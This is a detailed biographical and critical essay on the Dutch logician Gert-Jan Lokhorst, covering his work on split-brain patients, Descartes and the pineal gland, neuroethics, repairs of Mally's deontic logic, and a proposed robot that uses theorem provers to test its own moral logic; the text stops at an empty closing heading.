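# Gert-Jan Lokhorst, logician and philosopher at TU Delft

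## Education, academic posts and research on the brain

Gert-Jan Lokhorst (Gouda, 1957) is a Dutch philosopher who trained in medicine before he turned to logic. He taught in Rotterdam for fourteen years and in 2004 moved to Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where he taught ethics and the philosophy of science to engineers. He has published in an unusual combination of fields: deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence, the history of brain science, and neuroethics (the study of moral and legal questions raised by brain science and brain technology). His papers on logic include several repairs of the first formal deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926, and a 2011 design for a robot that tests its own moral logic.

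### Posts

According to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2018), Lokhorst completed a master's degree in medicine at Erasmus University Rotterdam in November 1980. By then he had spent two years as a student assistant to a university committee on philosophy and medicine. The Faculty of Philosophy employed him from 1981 to 1988, first as a student assistant and finally as a doctoral student. He completed a master's degree in philosophy with distinction in September 1985. According to his *Publications in Dutch*, his thesis on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* won the prize of the Internationale School voor Wijsbegeerte in Leusden for the best Dutch or Flemish master's thesis in philosophy of 1985–1986.

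In 1989 he worked on neural networks at the Institute for Language Technology and AI in Tilburg. He returned to Rotterdam in 1990 as a lecturer in logic and in the philosophy of information and communication technology, and received his doctorate there in March 1992. From 1993 to 1996 he also worked part-time at EURIDIS, the university's research institute for decision and information systems. He became a lecturer in the philosophy section at TU Delft in September 2004 and a senior researcher in 2008.

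Lokhorst most probably no longer holds a post at Delft, but no public statement by the university confirms this. His CV, which he dated February 2018, gives 2008 to 2023 as the dates of the senior post, so 2023 was presumably the planned end of the appointment. He turned 66 that year and most likely retired. He is not listed among the staff or guests on TU Delft's *People* page for the section, or among the members of 4TU, the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, although 4TU's list includes a few members marked "retired". Neither page has a notice of his departure.

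He has not stopped publishing, in any case. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an online reference work whose authors revise their entries every few years, has carried four by him, which Philosophie.ch's *Gert-Jan C. Lokhorst* page lists with their successive versions:

- "Mally's Deontic Logic" (2002). Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) brought out the latest revision on 30 January 2026.
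- "Descartes and the Pineal Gland" (2005, with a substantial revision in 2013). The encyclopedia has since retired *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* to its archives; the final version belongs to the Summer 2026 edition.
- "Molyneux's Problem" (2005, latest listed version 2021), with Marjolein Degenaar, on whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch.
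- "Philosophy of Technology" (2009, latest listed version 2023), with his Delft colleagues Maarten Franssen and Ibo van de Poel.

### The doctoral thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Logical Explorations in the Philosophy of Mind* (1992), Lokhorst applied modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", to three very different authors. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka had pointed out thirty years earlier that "A believes that" behaves much like "it is necessary that". If p is necessary and q follows from p, then q is necessary too. Similarly, if A is fully rational and believes p, and q follows from p, then A believes q, or is at least committed to it. If one accepts this parallel, the standard semantics of modal logic also applies to belief, so A believes p when p is true in every possible world that fits A's beliefs. One can then state a philosopher's remarks about thinking and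 perceiving as axioms and calculate what follows from them.

Aristotle discussed reflective awareness, the fact that we perceive that we see and hear, in *De anima* and *De somno*, but the two passages appear to contradict each other. Thomas Aquinas and Franz Brentano each dealt with the conflict by ignoring a different passage, as Lokhorst remarks. Lokhorst translated both passages into systems of perceptual logic and argued that they are consistent. Writers such as Richard Dawkins had claimed that a finite being cannot have unlimited self-consciousness because it would need an infinite series of mental states. Lokhorst considered this a fallacy that Aristotle had already warned against.

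The chapters on the early Wittgenstein concern sentences like "A thinks that p". Wittgenstein treated the everyday self as a collection of sentence-like thoughts, so "A thinks that p" means that one of A's thoughts says that p. But he also held that "'p' says that p" is nonsense because it tries to state what language can only show. Most commentators concluded that belief reports are nonsense too, and Lokhorst had once defended that reading in a paper he calls "fortunately unpublished". In the thesis he argued instead that belief reports are ordinary sentences whose truth depends entirely on the truth of the elementary sentences that describe the world. On this view, two people cannot differ in what they think unless some elementary fact differs too, which philosophers now call a supervenience claim.

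The third author was the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, who held that people from different cultures may follow different logics. Here Lokhorst used paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every other statement, and added operators for what is necessary according to some other logic. This makes it possible to describe a foreign standard of rationality without adopting it. He admitted that this illustrates Lévy-Bruhl's thesis rather than strictly formalising it.

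Lokhorst answered the charge of anachronism by comparing formal reconstructions of philosophers' views to theories in physics. A physical theory has to account for the facts, and a reconstruction has to account for the philosopher's statements. The philosopher need not have known the formal theory, just as nature need not know the laws it obeys. Textual evidence can refute a reconstruction, as data can refute a physical theory. The comparison is good but limited, because a dead philosopher supplies no data beyond the surviving text, and several incompatible reconstructions may fit a short, obscure passage equally well. A consistency proof shows that Aristotle can be read without contradiction, but it takes further argument to show that he should be read that way.

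### Counting the minds of split-brain patients

Lokhorst wrote about the split brain as a medical student in 1978, and in 1980 produced a 454-page survey of the philosophical literature on it. Surgeons create the condition when they cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Jarrett (2017) recalls in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks on split-brain* that the patients then responded in laboratory tasks as if they had two separate minds. In a typical test, the experimenter flashes a picture of a spoon at the far left of the visual field, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient, whose speech depends on the left hemisphere, reports seeing nothing, but the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out a spoon.

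A split-brain patient can seem both to believe and not to believe that there was a spoon. In *Counting the minds of split-brain patients* (1996), Lokhorst used two pieces of modal logic to argue that it is better to attribute two minds to the patient, each with consistent beliefs, than a single mind with contradictory ones.

In ordinary logics of belief, anyone who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". By this rule, the patient believes "there was a spoon and there was no spoon", and in classical logic everything follows from that contradiction. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's models of local reasoning avoid this by giving an agent several frames of mind, each with its own set of possible worlds. The agent counts as believing p if p is true in every world of at least one frame. Such an agent can believe p and believe not-p without believing the conjunction, because the two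 beliefs belong to different frames.

The other tool, from Raymond Jennings and Peter Schotch, is a logic that weakens the rule of combination by a measured amount. Write B for "the patient believes that". With two frames of mind the rule becomes:

B p and B q and B r, therefore B ((p and q) or (p and r) or (q and r)).

If three beliefs are spread over two frames, at least two of them must be in the same frame, and their conjunction is true in that frame. With only one frame, the ordinary rule applies, and with three frames it takes four beliefs to guarantee that two share a frame.

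The way the patient's beliefs combine therefore bears on how many minds the patient has. Two coherent minds would explain why only some of the beliefs combine, since each hemisphere combines its own beliefs in the normal way and nothing joins them across the cut. Someone who posits one incoherent mind has to accept the same pattern without an explanation.

James Baillie had rejected the choice between one mind and two a few years before. In *Split Brains and Single Minds* (1991), he held that to speak of one mind is only to note that thoughts hang together to a certain degree, not to posit something that explains why they do, and that there is no sharp line where one mind stops and two begin. This view fits poorly with Lokhorst's models, which need a whole number of frames, but he could reply that a model may be useful even where the count is partly a matter of convention. Elizabeth Schechter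 later argued for two minds. On the position described in WashU's *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, each patient contains two subjects of experience but is still "one of us", because of the way self-consciousness transforms a human being.

The evidence is a bigger concern than the metaphysics. According to the headline of Jarrett's 2017 report, the textbook account of split-brain patients will need rewriting. Lokhorst compared two descriptions of such a patient, and his preference for one of them matters less if these patients turn out to be less divided than the early experiments suggested.

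### Who first thought what about the brain

Lokhorst's historical papers are about who first proposed an idea, and in one of them he corrected his own earlier work. In 1982 he published an article on an ancient Greek theory that the two halves of the brain have different functions, and attributed the theory to Diocles of Carystus, a physician of the fourth century BC. He later withdrew the attribution in a paper that explicitly replaced the first, arguing that the theory can hardly have existed before the third century BC, which is too late for Diocles.

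Lokhorst also defended the originality of René Descartes' theory that the soul is joined most directly to the pineal gland, a small organ near the centre of the brain. Several historians thought Descartes had borrowed the idea. Jules Soury wrote in 1899 that contemporaries of Descartes had defended it before him or at the same time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington suggested two earlier sources, the Syrian Christian physician Costa ben Luca (about 864–923) and the French physician Jean Fernel (1497–1558), and the historian Lynn Thorndike accused Descartes of repeating Costa "without acknowledgement". In *The Originality of Descartes' Theory About the Pineal Gland* (2001), Lokhorst and Timo Kaitaro examined the documents and rejected all these claims.

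Soury's best evidence was a thesis that Jean Cousin defended at the Paris medical school on 24 January 1641. It held that the pineal gland is the seat of the *sensus communis*, the faculty that unites what the separate senses report. Descartes did not publish his full account until 1649, but exactly one month before Cousin's defence he had written a long letter to Marin Mersenne in Paris, answering a question from someone "who wants to defend in public what I have said about it". That letter contains everything Cousin said about the gland: it is the only unpaired part, it lies in the middle of the brain's cavities, and the double images from two eyes and two ears must come together there. Descartes does not name the questioner, so identifying him as Cousin is an inference, but the dates support it well. In March 1641 Descartes wrote to Mersenne again about objections raised in "the dispute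 about the pineal gland", and the only such dispute Lokhorst and Kaitaro could find was Cousin's.

The case against Costa and Fernel is that both meant the vermis of the cerebellum, not the pineal gland. Costa described the vermis as a worm-like body that moves up and down and acts as a valve between the chambers of the brain. In his account, when it rises, spirit flows to the rear chamber and we remember; when it drops, spirit collects in the middle chamber and we think. This was supposed to explain why people look up when they try to recall something and bow their heads when they reason. Thorndike got the valve the wrong way round, tying thinking to the open position. Sherrington made the same mistake, so Lokhorst and Kaitaro conclude that he relied on Thorndike's paraphrase and not on Costa's treatise.

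They then put forward a better candidate than any of their opponents had found, the tenth-century physician Ibn al-Jazzar. He transferred Costa's valve to the pineal gland, and a Latin translation of his treatise had been in print since 1515. Descartes could have read it, though nothing indicates that he did. The two theories still differ a good deal. Ibn al-Jazzar's gland is a valve and serves only recollection, while Descartes's gland moves slightly in all directions and serves every mental faculty. Descartes also gave a reason for his choice, which Ibn al-Jazzar did not. He argued that the soul is simple and indivisible, so its organ must be single too, which rules out even the vermis because it can be divided into two halves.

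New evidence could always overturn a claim that nobody anticipated a theory, and the paper itself gives reason for caution. In the second century, Galen harshly criticized some unnamed people for believing that the pineal gland regulates the flow of spirit, so some people thought the gland important long before Descartes. Lokhorst and Kaitaro conclude only that Descartes's theory is "more original than is usually supposed", which seems right. Descartes was new in wanting to attach the soul to a single point of the body, where earlier writers had given it a whole region.

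### Neuroethics

In 2007 the Dutch research council NWO awarded Lokhorst about 400,000 euros for a project on the moral, legal and philosophical aspects of neuroscience and neurotechnology. He organised a workshop on the ethics of brain imaging at Delft that October and became an associate editor of the journal *Neuroethics*, a role that TU Delft's research portal lists for 2012 to 2015. He wrote a chapter on criminal intent, *Mens rea, logic and the brain* (2011). The title of one of his *Lectures in English and German*, "Mind reading, brain scans and neuro-scams", suggests that he is sceptical of some claims about brain scans.

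He explained that attitude in *Free will cannot be found anywhere in the brain* (2007), an interview with Joost Panhuysen for the university magazine *Delft Outlook*. Lokhorst said that free will, morality and responsibility are useful concepts that we cannot live without, but that nobody will ever locate free will in the brain, any more than love or hunger, and that the concept is useless for scientific purposes. He wanted to show an "unbridgeable gap" between everyday and legal language and the language of brain scientists. He concluded that a court should look at what the accused did, not at the accused's brain. In his view, judges should be wary of a lawyer who argues that a tumour is the real killer, and legislators should be even more wary, since laws based on the best science of 1870 would have been obsolete by 1930.

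Panhuysen challenged this, asking whether the two languages could complement each other and whether an accused person could argue that faulty wiring caused the act. The second question raises the serious objection that if a brain defect produced the act, a court that looks only at behaviour may miss what excuses it. Lokhorst answered "Sometimes" to the first question. To the second he replied that the issue was fundamental and that senior officials at two Dutch ministries were studying its consequences for legislation, which barely answers it. He also allowed that brain research might one day produce results "spectacular and relevant enough" to carry weight in a judgment. This is hard to reconcile with an unbridgeable gap, which would make any result irrelevant, however spectacular. He could have kept his tumour example while defending the weaker claim that brain evidence counts in court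 only when it bears on what a person was able to understand or control.

When asked whether brain research would ever let us read a person's mind, Lokhorst said no. He appealed to externalism, a widely held but disputed view in the philosophy of mind, which holds that the content of a thought depends largely on things outside the thinker's head. Someone who sees only the brain therefore does not see what the thought is about. This is a good argument against reading minds from brain activity alone, but it is weaker against an investigator who can combine brain data with knowledge of the person's surroundings and history.

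His complaint about neuromarketing was more practical. Researchers claimed that the name Coca-Cola produces a stronger response in the brain than the name Pepsi. Lokhorst doubted that anyone could pick out a favourite soft drink in the brain's "giant cacophony", and pointed out that colouring a minute difference bright red can make it look impressive. Bad science of this kind can still do harm, since an employer who wrongly believes that a scan reveals character may turn down a good applicant.

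Lokhorst based the protection of memory on a different theory, the extended mind hypothesis, which he took to mean that we should treat what is inside the mind in the same way as what is outside it. On this view, since we may not tear up someone's notepad, we may not erase their memory either. He thought erasing memories might help traumatised people, but worried that a person who could remove every bad experience would never grow up.

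Lokhorst criticised his own profession, telling Panhuysen that ethicists tend to over-dramatise and that their role will remain marginal because people sooner or later use any technology they can get. Yet a year earlier he and Jeroen van den Hoven had given a talk on brain imaging and neuroengineering subtitled "A plea for precaution".

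## Repairing the first logic of obligation

Deontic logic is a tool for checking reasoning about duties. Someone who accepts a set of rules can use it to work out what else the rules commit them to and whether the rules conflict. Modern systems take obligation as basic and define the other concepts from it: A is forbidden if not-A is obligatory, and permitted if not-A is not obligatory. Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven used such a logic to formalise moral discourse about information technology, but most of Lokhorst's papers in the field are about its first system and that system's flaws.

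### Mally's five principles and the collapse

Lokhorst and colleagues recount in their encyclopedia entry that Ernst Mally became interested in the logic of obligation in 1919, when everybody was talking about self-determination. He tried to clarify what the word meant and found that he first had to understand "ought". In his 1926 book, he added five principles to classical propositional logic. Below, u stands for whatever is unconditionally obligatory, → for material implication and ¬ for "not". Mally treated "A requires B" as short for A → OB.

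| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| 1. If A requires B, and if B then C, then A requires C. | ((A → OB) & (B → C)) → (A → OC) |
| 2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C. | ((A → OB) & (A → OC)) → (A → O(B & C)) |
| 3. To say that A requires B is to say that "if A then B" is obligatory. | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) |
| 4. The unconditionally obligatory is obligatory. | Ou |
| 5. The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation. | ¬(u → O¬u) |

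In 1939 Karl Menger showed that the five axioms, though they all sound reasonable, make A obligatory exactly when A is the case. Both halves of the proof depend on the fact that a material implication is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true.

From "A is the case" to "A is obligatory":

1. Suppose A is true.
2. Then u → A is true, because its second part is true.
3. By principle 4, u is obligatory. Principle 1 carries obligation along any true implication, so A is obligatory too.

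From "A is obligatory" to "A is the case":

1. Suppose A is obligatory but false.
2. Then A → ¬u is true, because its first part is false.
3. Also, u → OA is true, because its second part is true. In Mally's terms, u requires A.
4. By principle 1, u therefore requires ¬u, which principle 5 forbids. So A cannot be false.

Suppose Tom has promised to return a book today but keeps it. Then "u → Tom keeps the book" is true, whatever u may be, and the first proof implies that he ought to keep it. The second proof implies that he never had a duty to return it, because if he had, his failure would make "Tom returns the book → ¬u" true, and u would require its own negation. So nobody can break a duty in this system. Menger himself complained that the sign for "ought" had become superfluous, since one could insert it or cancel it anywhere.

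Mally never wrote down the formula A ↔ OA, but he called thirteen of his thirty-five numbered theorems "surprising". He defended them anyway, arguing that he had discovered a notion of correct willing, or willing in accordance with the facts. Few readers were persuaded, and after Menger hardly any logician took the system seriously.

### Is the classical "if" to blame?

Lokhorst (1999), in *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, argued that the trouble lay more in Mally's use of classical logic to express his informal principles than in the principles themselves. Someone who says "if B then C" normally means that B has something to do with C, but Tom's keeping the book has nothing to do with u. Lokhorst therefore kept the five principles and replaced classical logic with the relevant logic R, in which "if B then C" requires a real connection between B and C.

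In R, the first proof fails at step 2 because u → A no longer follows from A. That step relies on the classical law A → (B → A), which Lokhorst (2006) calls the "archetypical fallacy of relevance" in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*. The second proof fails at step 2, because A → ¬u does not follow from ¬A, and at step 3, because u → OA does not follow from OA.

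Blocking two proofs does not rule out a third, so in *Mally's Deontic Logic* (2004), Lokhorst and Lou Goble used MaGIC, a program by the logician John Slaney that searches for small truth tables for non-classical logics. One of their tables has six truth values, numbered 0 to 5, and every theorem of the relevant system always takes the value 1, 3 or 5. But A → OA takes the value 0 when A has the value 1, and OA → A takes the value 2 when A has the value 2, so neither is a theorem. Lokhorst later used a computer to compare seven logics in a similar way.

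There was a less drastic proposal. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen had suggested strict implication, on which "if A then B" means that A cannot be true without B. Lokhorst and Goble showed that this is not enough:

1. OA → OA is trivially true, so by principle 3 it is obligatory that OA → A.
2. On strict implication everything implies a necessary truth, so OA → A implies A → A.
3. By principle 1, A → A is then obligatory.
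4. By principle 3 again, A → OA.

In R this argument fails at step 2.

The relevant system has a serious defect of its own, which Lokhorst set out in *Anderson’s Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (2008). One of the system's theorems is A → O¬O¬A, or "everything that is the case ought to be permitted". If there is slavery, it follows that slavery ought to be permitted. The derivation needs the axiom (A → B) → (OA → OB), and Lokhorst concluded that this axiom must be dropped. He preferred a rule that allows the step from OA to OB only when A → B is provable, not merely true.

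This concession is bigger than it looks because the axiom is a simplified form of Mally's principle 1. Another example in the encyclopedia entry also counts against the principle. If a thief ought to go to jail, and he is so ill that jail will kill him, then by principle 1 he ought to die. The entry partly blames material implication, but jail and death really are connected here, so a relevant "if" would probably not help. The 1999 diagnosis seems to be half right. The full collapse requires classical logic, but principle 1 is wrong on any ordinary reading of "if", and the 2026 version of the entry particularly blames principles 1 and 3. Lokhorst had been careful in 1999, writing, "We do not wish to defend any of the systems we have discussed."

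### The intuitionistic versions

Lokhorst's other repair replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which showing that A cannot be false does not establish that A is true. The law A → (B → A) remains, so the first half of the collapse can still be derived. The derivation of the second half now ends with "not not A" instead of A.

In *An Intuitionistic Reformulation of Mally's Deontic Logic* (2013), Lokhorst added Mally's principles to this logic, together with O(A or ¬A), "it ought to be the case that A or not A". This makes OA equivalent to ¬¬A. The system keeps almost everything Mally proved and avoids OA → A, but it still follows from Tom's keeping the book that he ought to keep it. Permission also becomes equivalent to obligation. "A is permitted" means ¬O¬A, which amounts to A preceded by four negations, and in intuitionistic logic four negations reduce to two, which is OA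 again. A reviewer on the mathematics portal MaRDI pointed out that O¬A is also equivalent to ¬A, so a thing is forbidden exactly when it does not happen. The reviewer also doubted that an intuitionist would have any reason to accept O(A or ¬A) if O really meant "ought".

Lokhorst agreed that the system is "unacceptable as a deontic logic", but he found a use for it as a lax logic. This does not help Mally's attempt to found ethics, but computer scientists use lax logics to verify circuits and to control access to secure systems. In a lax logic, OA means roughly that A is correct up to certain constraints. A → OA is then desirable, because whatever is correct without qualification is also correct up to constraints.

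The formula O(A or ¬A) still bothered Lokhorst because Mally had never stated it. He removed it in *An Alternative Intuitionistic Version of Mally's Deontic Logic* (2016) and gave a short proof that the new system cannot derive it. Deleting every O from the system turns each of Mally's principles into a theorem of intuitionistic logic (principle 1, for instance, becomes the statement that implications can be chained). The rules of inference preserve this, so everything the system proves becomes a theorem of intuitionistic logic when every O is deleted. But O(A or ¬A) becomes "A or ¬A", the law of excluded middle, which is not a theorem of intuitionistic logic.

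The same test shows that permission no longer implies obligation. This is an improvement, but the new version loses five of the theorems Mally stated, while the old one lost only one. It also keeps A → OA, so it still fails as an account of duty for the main reason the old one did. Lokhorst argued only that the new version is "in a sense" more adequate, meaning more faithful to Mally.

### Why not use standard deontic logic?

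Since the many repairs to Mally's system still leave problems, one may wonder why anyone should start from it. Standard deontic logic avoids the collapse without giving up any classical law. Standefer (2026), in *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered*, sets out its usual semantics, in which OA is true if A is true in every world that stands in a certain relation to ours. One can think of these as the worlds where people do what they ought to. Tom returns the book in all of them but keeps it in ours, so the semantics correctly describes him as breaking a duty. Neither half of the collapse follows, because our world need not be one of those worlds.

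If this works, Mally's system is at best a historical curiosity, and several logicians have treated it as one. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa mentioned it "only by way of curiosity", and Ota Weinberger called Mally's naivety "astonishing".

Lokhorst and Goble replied that two changes turn Mally's system into standard deontic logic plus the statement that u is obligatory. The first is to treat "A requires B" as a basic notion rather than an abbreviation of A → OB, and to define OA as "a tautology requires A". The second is to weaken principle 1 to a rule that applies only when B → C is provable. They concluded that Mally's effort merits "rehabilitation rather than contempt". Stefania Centrone reached an equivalent system by weakening principle 1 and dropping principle 3. Her *Notes on Mally's Deontic Logic and the Collapse of Seinsollen and Sein* (2013) traces which axioms cause the collapse.

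This is a convincing defence of Mally's reputation, but it gives little practical reason to read his book, since anyone who wants a working logic can begin with the standard system.

Lokhorst and Goble also compared the repairs by counting mismatches, which are formulas that Mally found plausible but the repaired system cannot prove, or that he found surprising but it can prove. The relevant system has 12 mismatches and the modified classical one has 20. I doubt that the count shows much, because Mally's original system, which collapses, has only 13 (his own surprising theorems) and so does better than standard deontic logic by this measure.

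A better argument for the relevant approach does not involve Mally. Suppose Tom has promised Ann the book and has also promised someone else that he will not give it to her. Then he ought to give it to her and ought not to. In standard deontic logic, the two duties combine into a duty to bring about a contradiction, which makes everything obligatory, including burning the book. In a relevant logic, a contradiction does not imply everything, so the two duties can conflict without making everything else obligatory. Standefer takes this to be a good reason for relevant deontic logic, but he considers R stronger than the arguments require. He also treats O as basic instead of following Alan Ross Anderson's approach, as Lokhorst did.

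### Anderson's logic of prudence

In 1967 the American logician Anderson built a deontic logic by adding a single constant, V, to R. V stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing". He defined OA as ¬A → V, so that A is obligatory if failing to do A leads to the bad thing. An equivalent definition is e → A, where e is "the good thing", the negation of V. Lokhorst's relevant version of Mally's system is closely related to this logic.

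The meaning of e was less clear. Lokhorst's 2006 paper lists readings that range from "what morality requires" to "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", most of which he thought "sound like poetry rather than logic". He found a more exact answer by adding quantifiers over propositions, which made e provably equivalent to "all obligations are fulfilled". If e is true, so is everything it implies, which is precisely what is obligatory. Conversely, e implies itself, so it is one of the obligations and is true if they are all fulfilled.

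In 1968 Anderson used the same device for prudence, safety and risk, and called the result "eubouliatic logic", from the Greek for "prudent". He called A safe, or without risk, if A → G, meaning that A guarantees the good thing, G. In his example, any of the twenty possible opening moves in chess is safe in the sense that it guarantees that nobody has broken the rules.

Lokhorst objected in 2008 that this definition counts far too much as safe. "John drinks a glass of water and detonates a bomb" implies "John drinks a glass of water", so if drinking the water guarantees the good thing, drinking it and detonating the bomb guarantees it too. If the definition counts the drink as safe, it must also count the drink and the bomb together as safe. The chess example fails in the same way, because adding a couple of extra kings to a legal opening position makes it illegal.

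He proposed that A is safe if it does *not* guarantee the *bad* thing, in symbols ¬(A → V). Drinking water is safe because it does not guarantee disaster. Drinking water and detonating a bomb is unsafe because it does, and the logic does not allow us to infer that the combination is safe from the fact that drinking water is. Lokhorst did not think he had captured safety in general. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has eleven senses of the word, and many of its uses involve causes, probabilities and time, which this logic cannot express.

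He returned to the subject in a talk, *The Fuzzy Logic of Prudence and Caution* (2015), and a chapter, *Fuzzy Eubouliatic Logic* (2017). Because people say "somewhat prudent" and "very prudent", Lokhorst inferred that prudence, unlike pregnancy, comes in degrees and needs a fuzzy logic, one with degrees of truth between false and true. He therefore added the axiom "(A → B) or (B → A)" to R. This axiom in effect makes any two statements comparable in their degree of truth. Since he only added an axiom, everything he had proved about prudence before still holds. That is convenient, but it also means that fuzziness makes little difference to the results. The system in the talk also has no operators for "somewhat" or "very", the words that motivated it.

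Anderson had been "far from satisfied" with his own terminology, but Lokhorst declared himself "completely satisfied" with his, partly because he now identified safety with caution. He defined "it is cautious that A" as ¬(¬A → G), meaning that not doing A does not guarantee the good thing. He cited his 2008 paper for the identification, but that paper defined safety differently. Its definition is better, because the new one brings back the problem of the bomb. If it is cautious that John drinks the water, then it is also cautious that he drinks it and detonates the bomb. This is because if he does not drink the water, he does not do both, so if not doing both guaranteed the good thing, not drinking would guarantee it as well.

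## A robot that tests its own moral logic

Lokhorst's papers on Mally used programs that search for proofs and counterexamples. In *Computational Meta-Ethics* (*Minds and Machines*, 2011), he proposed building such programs into a robot so that it could check the logic it uses to reason about right and wrong. He had presented the idea in Barcelona in July 2009.

Lokhorst's argument starts from the growing number of robots in hospitals, in law enforcement and on the battlefield. He wrote that one could argue that only an "explicit ethical agent", the philosopher James Moor's term for a machine that follows moral rules represented in it, is sure to behave correctly. (Lokhorst rejected such agents in 2013.) But a set of rules may be inconsistent, incomplete, or inappropriate by the standards of another set, depending partly on the logic used to draw conclusions from it. So the robot should to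 some extent be able to reason about its own moral reasoning. Lokhorst called this field computational meta-ethics. He thought computers would check the rules more easily and reliably than the people who design or deploy the robots.

### Seven logics and four test formulas

The robot has nine modules. One contains Mally's five principles of obligation, which in classical logic make A obligatory exactly when A is the case. Seven others each contain a different logic, and the logic that is switched on determines what "if A then B" means in Mally's principles:

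- a weak logic of strict implication
- Ł, Jan Łukasiewicz's logic with infinitely many degrees of truth
- H, Arend Heyting's intuitionistic logic
- R, the relevant logic that Lokhorst had used to repair Mally's system
- RM, which is R plus the axiom A → (A → A)
- RM3, which is R plus the axioms (¬A & B) → (A → B) and "A or (A → B)"
- KR, which is R plus the axiom (A & ¬A) → B, so that a contradiction implies everything

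The ninth module is a monitor that tests the logics on four formulas. It accepts a logic if the fourth formula, but none of the first three, can be derived from that logic together with Mally's principles.

| Name | Formula | In words | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A → OA | Whatever is the case is obligatory. | no |
| T2 | OA → A | Whatever is obligatory is the case. | no |
| T3 | O(A or B) → (OA or OB) | If one of two things is obligatory, then the first is or the second is. | no |
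| D | OA → ¬O¬A | If something is obligatory, its opposite is not. | yes |

T3 is undesirable because duties often leave a choice. If Tom has lost a library book, he may have a duty to replace it or pay for it without having a duty to do either one in particular.

For each formula, the monitor starts two kinds of program at the same time. The theorem prover Prover9 looks for a proof. The countermodel generators Mace4 and MaGIC look for a countermodel, an assignment of truth values that satisfies all the axioms but not the formula. No formula has both, so at most one side can succeed, and a short script waits until one of them finishes. The monitor rejects a logic at the first wrong result. Until the monitor accepts or rejects a logic, it remains undecided.

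In the results below, + means that the formula is derivable and − that it is not.

| Logic | T1 | T2 | T3 | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | + | + | + | + | fails on T1, T2, T3 |
| Ł | + | + | + | + | fails on T1, T2, T3 |
| H | + | − | − | + | fails on T1 |
| R | − | − | − | − | fails on D |
| RM | − | − | + | − | fails on T3 and D |
| RM3 | − | + | + | + | fails on T2 and T3 |
| KR | − | − | − | + | passes |

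The strict logic and Ł fail because the full collapse is still derivable in them, and once OA is equivalent to A, T3 and D follow trivially. Many stronger logics fail for the same reason. C. I. Lewis's systems S1 to S5 prove everything the strict logic proves, and the Łukasiewicz logics with finitely many truth values prove everything Ł proves.

H blocks T2 but not T1, as in Lokhorst's intuitionistic repairs. RM and RM3 add axioms to R that bring back T3, and RM3 brings back T2 as well. R itself avoids all three undesirable formulas but cannot derive D. KR can, because of its extra axiom. In outline:

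1. Suppose A and ¬A are both obligatory. By Mally's second principle, A & ¬A is obligatory too.
2. In KR a contradiction implies everything, so by the first principle everything is obligatory, including u → ¬u, where u is the unconditionally obligatory.
3. By the third principle, u then requires ¬u, which the fifth principle forbids.

In R this argument fails at step 2.

Prover9 took several hours to derive T1 and T2 in Ł, and the printed proofs are 96 and 129 lines long. Lokhorst included them partly to show that nobody should attempt this kind of reasoning without a computer, but they are not very good evidence for that, because Menger's two short proofs of the collapse also work in Ł with small changes. Ł keeps the two laws they need, A → (B → A) and ¬A → (A → B). The program presumably took so long because it had to build every elementary step from the bare axioms. Refuting T3 in H took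 "some human ingenuity" as well as the computer.

The paper misprints one axiom of H, the usual law A → (¬A → B), as A → (¬A → A), which is an instance of another axiom, A → (B → A). The table is correct either way, because the derivations of T1 and D do not need this law, and dropping it cannot make an underivable formula derivable. Lokhorst also published a one-page erratum (2011) in the same volume of the journal.

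### What the test misses

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, discussed the paper in 2011. One did not find four formulas very reassuring, because some innocent-looking deontic logics can prove that murder is obligatory, and none of the four would catch this. Another replied that a pure logic is not much use without axioms about the subject at hand, and that each added axiom may make the system inconsistent. That risk is a good reason to automate the checking, but it does not answer the first reader's objection.

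The objection applies even to KR, the only logic that passes. Suppose that if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently. A gentle murder is a murder, so by Mally's first principle, if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him. As with the thief who would die in jail, a relevant "if" does not prevent this conclusion. KR also inherits from R the theorem that everything that is the case ought to be permitted, a defect Lokhorst himself pointed out in 2008.

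Both results come from Mally's principles, which the robot cannot change. It can switch the seven logics on and off, but Lokhorst fixed the principles and the monitor in advance. This fits poorly with his argument that a robot's moral rules may be unsatisfactory. The design also contains no concrete rules, such as a ban on harming civilians, for the robot to examine.

The designer also has to choose the test formulas, and people may disagree about which to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally reluctantly accepted T2 because it seemed to follow from premises he could not fault. A monitor built to his standards would not have counted T2 against RM3. One LessWrong reader wondered what principles would lead a robot to write such a list by itself. Lokhorst did not say, though he listed other criteria as a topic for further work.

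D is the most doubtful of the four. R fails only because it cannot derive D, which is also why it tolerates conflicting duties. The test is meant to protect the robot from inconsistent rules, but it selects KR, in which two conflicting duties imply everything and so make the rules useless. D has some use while engineers are still checking the rules, because any conflict then produces a contradiction that a theorem prover can find. But a robot that meets an unforeseen conflict at work would be better off with R.

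Lokhorst mentioned another advantage of R. It is the only one of the seven logics that, combined with Mally's principles, avoids "is-ought fallacies", which he defined as theorems of the form A → OB or A → ¬OB where neither A nor B contains O or u. Losing this advantage when the robot rejects R matters less than the trouble with conflicting duties. KR commits the fallacy in (A & ¬A) → OB, for example, because a contradiction implies everything in KR, and this is harmless as long as the robot's beliefs are consistent. Whether R avoids the fallacies also depends on the definition. "Everything that is the case ought to be permitted" clearly goes from "is" to "ought", but it does not count because the part after "ought" contains a second O.

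### Waiting for an answer

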